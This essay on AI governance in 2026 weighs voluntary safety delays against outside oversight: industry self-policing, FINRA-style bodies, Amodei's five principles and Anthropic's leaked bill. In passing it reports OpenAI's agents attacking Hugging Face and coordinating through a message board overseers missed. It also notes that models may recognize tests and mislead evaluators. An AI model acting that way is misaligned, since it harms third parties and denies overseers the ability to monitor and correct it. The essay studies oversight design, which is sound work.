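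In June, Anthropic had argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic meant this, and said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." The delay counts against that view, because a company going at full speed would not move more than 100 people off other work and delay its next model by six weeks.

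It also came at an awkward time, because Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest stock market debut on record, and now had investors to answer to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares were trading about 8% higher on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but if shareholders do tolerate such delays, C in the worked example is smaller than companies fear.

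Some of the work also protects Anthropic itself. If thieves copied its model's parameters, the company would lose its most valuable property, so it has a strong reason to prevent theft. This makes the 18,000 security issues more worrying. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, a strong motive was not enough to find these flaws until better tools arrived. Alignment work is a better test of the company's willingness to protect others, because more of its benefit goes to them, but Anthropic did not announce how it divided the six weeks between security and alignment.

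Amodei openly gave a further reason for the delay. He said Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrated its belief in the principles it wanted Congress to turn into law. A delay meant partly to bring about binding rules is weak evidence that companies would continue to make such delays if nobody expected any rules.

### Why careful companies ask for common rules

Huang and Zuckerberg could correctly reply that companies did all this without a law requiring it, which counts against any claim that companies will always put speed first. OpenAI also wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

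In the same statement, however, OpenAI gave that cost as a reason for shared standards. It said it increasingly has to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Like the company with a 50% share in the worked example, OpenAI seems willing to be careful but worried that other labs may not be.

Both companies held this view before their own models had caused trouble. In early June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic said at the time that a pause would hold only if the other leading labs took part and could show that they had slowed down.

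A cynic would say that both companies want rules to hold back their rivals. They may well benefit in that way, which is a good reason to distrust their estimates of what the pauses cost them. But distrusting those estimates doesn't strengthen the premise that companies have reason to find, report and fix failures. If the pauses cost as much as the companies claim, competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage and limits how cautious they can be. If the pauses cost little, they are weak evidence of what these companies would do when a delay was expensive.

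Without legislation requiring it, OpenAI began publishing its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Rivals can use them to judge how quickly OpenAI is advancing, which may reassure a company considering slowing down. But OpenAI reports the figures itself, and they measure what its models can do, not how carefully it trains them.

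## What outside checks would add

OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and a rival deciding whether to slow down has to trust them. An outside check would give the rival better evidence, but such checks take time and money, and regulators also make mistakes. Whether developers should be left to regulate themselves depends on how well the alternatives would work, and other industries have tried several.

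### Three industries that policed themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required its members to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. But in the programme's first years, no independent inspector checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that ignored them.

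King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution between 1987 and 1996. They used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report by law, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, and compared factories of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation.

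If Responsible Care also led non-members to clean up, this comparison would miss that benefit. The result is still evidence against relying on promises without penalties. King and Lenox could make the comparison only because a law had forced companies to publish their emissions, and AI companies publish no data as uniform on their failures.

American nuclear operators have a better record. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit and grade each plant, then report to the chief executive of the company that runs it, who also learns how the company's plants compare with others. Rees (1994) called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant might have closed them all. Plants became much more reliable in the following years, but the government's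 Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules then, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the institute caused.

Peer pressure from the institute had much more force at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once the commission had closed it. The institute had criticized the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left.

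In the securities business, the law supports self-policing. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms must join to trade, and FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and can hear appeals. Thomas, who wants a similar body for AI, acknowledges that this system has had scandals, such as the enormous fraud Bernie Madoff hid among thousands of honest brokers. FINRA later set up a whistleblower office, and Thomas thinks such lessons give the system an advantage over an untested design.

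These cases suggest that self-policing needs someone with access to the company's internal operations and a penalty that the company fears. It also helps if an accident at one company hurts the others, but that may not be enough in AI. Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could teach one another about safety without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident can help their business as well as hurt it. In that respect they are more like brokers, who follow common rules because the law requires them to.

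The industry's existing joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, looks more like Responsible Care. Thomas points out that the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervisor, and that xAI does not belong to it.

### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first submit new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. SiliconANGLE reports that developers would also work with the body on critical flaws found after release. Developers would still learn from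 deployment under this plan, but an outside body would be involved both before and after release.

The oversight body Hassabis proposes could also coordinate a slowdown if it found a major risk, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). That would help a company that is willing to delay a model only if its rivals do the same. At present, an agreement between rivals to delay might break antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of cooperation between competitors. Thomas argues that Congress could remove this obstacle by giving the body a legal basis, as it did for brokers.

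In its voluntary stage, the plan would have the same weakness as Responsible Care. A review in the 30 days before release would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that led it was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published a month before Hassabis's essay, describes a similar body in more detail. Companies would join if they had trained a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used. That threshold would apply until someone developed a better test based on what models can do. The companies would fund the body, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. A federal agency would have a veto.

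Google's plan begins with a modest check, a yearly audit of whether each company had followed its own safety framework. But most of those frameworks are vague, and a company that promised only to "consider" a pause could pass the audit without pausing. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents, such as the summaries that companies publish with their models. No such document would have mentioned the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May and June. The company could also respond to the findings before the auditor completed the report. The report would then go to the new body in confidence, so recruits and customers could not use the results to choose between companies.

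Google presents these audits as a temporary step until the body has its own standards, after which auditors could examine the models themselves. That would be a much stronger check, but its value would depend on how soon it began, and Google sets no date.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls enforcement the least developed part of such proposals and tries to develop it. In his version, examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three seats, and the government supervisor could write a rule itself if the board failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline. He expects this threat to keep the board active, since companies would rather draft the rules themselves.

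Suppose a model scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk. Under the rules Thomas imagined in his earlier article, its developer would have to run further tests before release. Poor results would mean more safeguards or no release. If the developer released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend it and impose a fine. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency could go to court.

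This arrangement would strengthen the motive premise most. A fine makes releasing a faulty model more expensive for the developer even if other people suffer most of the harm, and a rival under the same rules cannot gain a head start by skipping the tests. The body would also know more than any single developer, because it could examine all of them and spot a trick that worked on several companies' models.

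### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside a company, as METR's team does at Anthropic. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too, Hindustan Times reported. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July that would require such evaluators.

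Embedded evaluators mainly help discover problems. They can read logs that outsiders never see, and they have less reason than a manager under deadline to treat a warning as routine. When OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that a test could continue, an evaluator who saw the same alert might have taken it to someone with the authority to stop the run. But evaluators could also have missed the alert, because six people cannot watch everything that thousands of agents do.

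A company can ignore what even good evaluators find. The nuclear institute had excellent inspectors at Peach Bottom, but the plant's owner did little about their findings for years. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common standards of measurement, a way to inform people outside the company when a model fails a check, and a duty to fix what is wrong.

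Musk has suggested that the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they would also have an interest in exaggerating them. Developers would also be reluctant to show unreleased models to the companies most likely to copy them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies on similar checks. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but argued that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An external auditor is still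 an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, if the auditor is free to report bad news.

### OpenAI's limits without an enforcer

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI called for both voluntary standards and binding rules. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in September that the company would help build an industry effort "with or without government support", and that such standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. The voluntary effort makes sense if it fills the gap until a law passes, but it would do harm if legislators took it as a reason to wait.

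Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on 22 November for limits on AI development that companies would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he expects that AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027, and that monitoring would not improve as quickly. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reports his view that AI laboratories cannot handle the risks alone. This view is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that developers can make their systems safe on their own. Altman endorsed Pachocki's essay.

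Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea by proposing common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. The first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future.

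This proposal directly addresses the carry-over premise. Because a safeguard may stop working at a higher level of ability, the developer would need to provide evidence before reaching that level. The plan is weaker in how it measures ability. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, but Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. It also misses some improvements, such as those from letting a model reason step by step. A developer could therefore make its models considerably more capable while staying below the limit, so OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

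OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. If the companies enforce the limits themselves, each would have to trust its rivals to measure honestly, and any of them could drop out when the limits began to hurt. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, which suggests that even a company that took its promise seriously could drop out.

### Amodei's five principles

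Amodei published his own proposal a few hours before OpenAI's, and he was clearer about enforcement. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had contrasted his ideas with those of Hassabis and Altman. Hassabis wanted an equivalent of FINRA, and Altman wanted an international forum modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. His November essay sets out five principles for a law, which InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe.

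1. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.
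5. If a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up, the government could stop its training or deployment.

The first principle covers harm that occurs before release, which a safety case for training is also meant to prevent. The fourth gives people time to find a model's faults before they can influence the next model. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules, so passing a test would not protect a developer that knew about a danger the test had missed. States could also adopt stricter rules than the federal ones.

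Anthropic is already trying some of this, including its own waiting period. But it chose 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. The difference is understandable, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage. It also clearly shows that voluntary restraint can fall well short of what the company itself thinks is necessary.

The main proposals differ most in what would happen to a company that refused to cooperate.

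| Proposal | Consequence of refusing | Premise it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | None | Discovery |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | No deployment in the United States | Discovery and motive |
| Thomas's body | Suspension, fines or, at the extreme, a ban on operating | Motive |
| White House Accord | None in law | Discovery |
| OpenAI's common limits | Not specified | Carry-over |
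| Amodei's principles | The government could block training or deployment | Motive and carry-over |

None of them does much to strengthen the repair premise. An inspector can make a company retest a fix, or keep a model off the market until the fix works, but cannot recall an open-weight model or make a filter harder to bypass. Thomas comes closest to addressing open weights by proposing that the supervisor keep a register of models that have passed its tests, and that only registered models be deployed in the United States. Companies would probably obey this rule, but it would not stop a criminal from running an unregistered model on his own machine.

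### What already binds developers

Developers already face some outside compulsion. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These rules apply mainly to models on the European market, so they are less useful against a failure like the one in OpenAI's tests.

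California, Illinois and New York have also passed laws on frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It defines these incidents largely by injury, death or catastrophic risk, so some of the break-ins of 2026 might not have qualified. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

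The federal government has no law of this kind, but it has intervened anyway. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House later put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas describes this as improvised, and a developer probably could not have planned for it. Companies that oppose new rules are therefore mistaken if they assume the alternative is being left alone.

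By early December 2026, Congress had not acted on Amodei's or OpenAI's requests. The Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, which may make a law more likely. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI and could veto such a law.

### Whether regulators can keep up

Schmidt once objected that nobody in government could get the rules right, and that objection still has some merit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for compulsory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. Under the plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish testing by a deadline, and CAISI could not block a model even if it finished in time. Such tests would be limited by the agency's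 staff and equipment. The institute also notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Rules about models can also go out of date quickly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power it uses while running, which a limit on training would not cover. They propose regulating the large companies that build the most capable systems, whatever those systems look like, as American law already does with banks and insurers. Regulating the company would also make internal use easier to cover, since the company would have duties from the start.

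Another answer is to revise the rules as often as developers revise their models. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, warns that early regulation could be badly designed and get in the way of progress, but that a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop. He suggests that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep improving them, and that governments encourage this without fixing the details in law. This approach applies iterative deployment to the rules and has the same limits, because revising a poor rule comes too late if it has already allowed an irreversible accident.

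An industry body could move faster than most agencies. Under the procedure Thomas borrows from FINRA, minor rule changes take effect as soon as the body publishes them, and the supervisor has 60 days to reverse them. The body could also pay its engineers around $1 million a year, which Thomas thinks is necessary but Congress does not allow for civil servants. Congress could in principle give an ordinary agency the same freedom, but Thomas says it never has.

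American constitutional law makes it harder for a private regulator to act quickly. Courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials have the final say. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that any FINRA for AI would therefore exercise public power without enough accountability if supervision were loose, and acquire the delays it was supposed to avoid if supervision were tight. This argument seriously weakens the claim that such a body would be quick. It does less to weaken the claim that the body would know more than a government agency, because its experts would still have their knowledge if officials had to approve their rules.

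Regulators also don't have to match the companies' knowledge in every respect. Much of a developer's advantage comes from its records, and a law can require developers to let regulators inspect them. After only six days inside OpenAI, METR's three investigators were able to question the company's account of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Who would control the rules

Large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, whether the company's plan was another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat". Walker said a new body should learn from older ones about matters such as the make-up of its board, but he mostly argued that standards need to change as fast as the technology.

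Thomas argues that the cost of complying with safety rules would not keep out anyone who could otherwise compete, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. This is convincing as long as the rules apply only at the frontier. The danger would be that the threshold at which they apply is gradually lowered. He would therefore let the supervisor set it, since the companies have an interest in where it lies.

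Companies can also shape the rules by deciding what the rules cover. Google would apply its proposed system to cyberattacks and weapons, and leave widely used products to existing law. Gondwe (2026) criticizes the plan's definition of harm in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. An employer's model that marks down job applicants for their names would be among the products for which Google sees no need for a new regulator. Existing law forbids this discrimination, but the applicants still have no way to find out about it.

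Inspectors can lose their independence if the company they inspect pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and their factories cut their pollution.

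The experiment suggests that the main problem is letting the inspected company choose the inspector and set the fee, rather than industry money itself. Thomas would fund the body he proposes with a charge on computing power, which would make it less dependent on any one developer.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take fees from the developers they checked, as long as the fee didn't depend on what they found. If they discovered an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. But they could certify themselves, without a licence or any set standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank,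 predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price, much as the auditors in Gujarat had done.

Anthropic's draft also made it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. California uses the same figures to define which dangers a developer must assess, while the draft used them to limit when the government may act.

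The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met this test, since it killed nobody and no one has suggested the damage came close to $1 billion. A government that wanted to stop the model would have had to argue that something far worse was about to happen.

Critics also objected that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic told legislators that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

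In an essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite on two points. He wanted states to be free to go further and the government to be able to block unsafe models more readily. He promised to make such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock praised the essay but doubted the promise, because the leaked draft was the only federal bill that Anthropic had supported. He proposed writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company backs it. Until that happens, the draft is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic will accept when its lobbyists choose the wording.

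### Whether China would take the lead

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the most capable systems may eventually be Chinese. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that a pause in the United States alone might not reduce the danger, since the danger would then come from Chinese models. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up.

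The objection applies much more strongly to speed limits than to tests. A 30-day review delays each release by a month, but the developer can keep working on its next model during the review. If a developer must wait before using a model to help build its successor, the delays add up over generations. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each generation and cannot start until it is allowed to use the previous one. In two years it would complete about 4.1 generations with no wait, 3.8 with Anthropic's 14-day wait and 2.9 with a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range. This hypothetical example overstates the loss, because the developer could keep working with its older models during the wait. But a country that imposed the longer wait alone could quickly fall behind.

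Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He would stop exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres and act against the copying of American models. American companies could then be careful without losing their lead. The plan depends on how well the controls work, because any gaps would help China catch up during the waiting period. He also wants cooperation with China on safety, and in September the White House took a first step by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

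Foreign models raise a smaller version of the same problem inside the United States. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering foreign models that had not passed the American tests. He accepts that a determined person would get around the ban, but argues that businesses account for most use and would comply.

### Critics who want more

Some people think even Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Two or three months is short compared with the time some faults take to appear, and one of Anthropic's own break-ins went unnoticed for more than six months.

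More fundamentally, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose. Companies might then continue as dangerously as before, but "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, an outside evaluator would not help with the hardest part of the carry-over premise. A test does not improve when the government runs it instead of the developer, and a model that recognizes when it is being tested can mislead either one.

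The effect of outside checks would depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous before it can act, as in Anthropic's leaked draft, a model whose risks are poorly understood is more likely to be released than if the developer must show that it is safe. OpenAI's common limits and Amodei's fifth principle are both closer to putting the burden on the developer, but neither specifies how much evidence would be enough.

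Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would settle that decision by law rather than leave it to a tester. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states would build such systems first and that people would lose great benefits in medicine and science. He believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

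The first two reasons are about drawbacks, which have to be weighed against the size of the danger. The last is a promise about what one company would do if it changed its mind. Under a law, someone outside the company could reach that conclusion before the company does.
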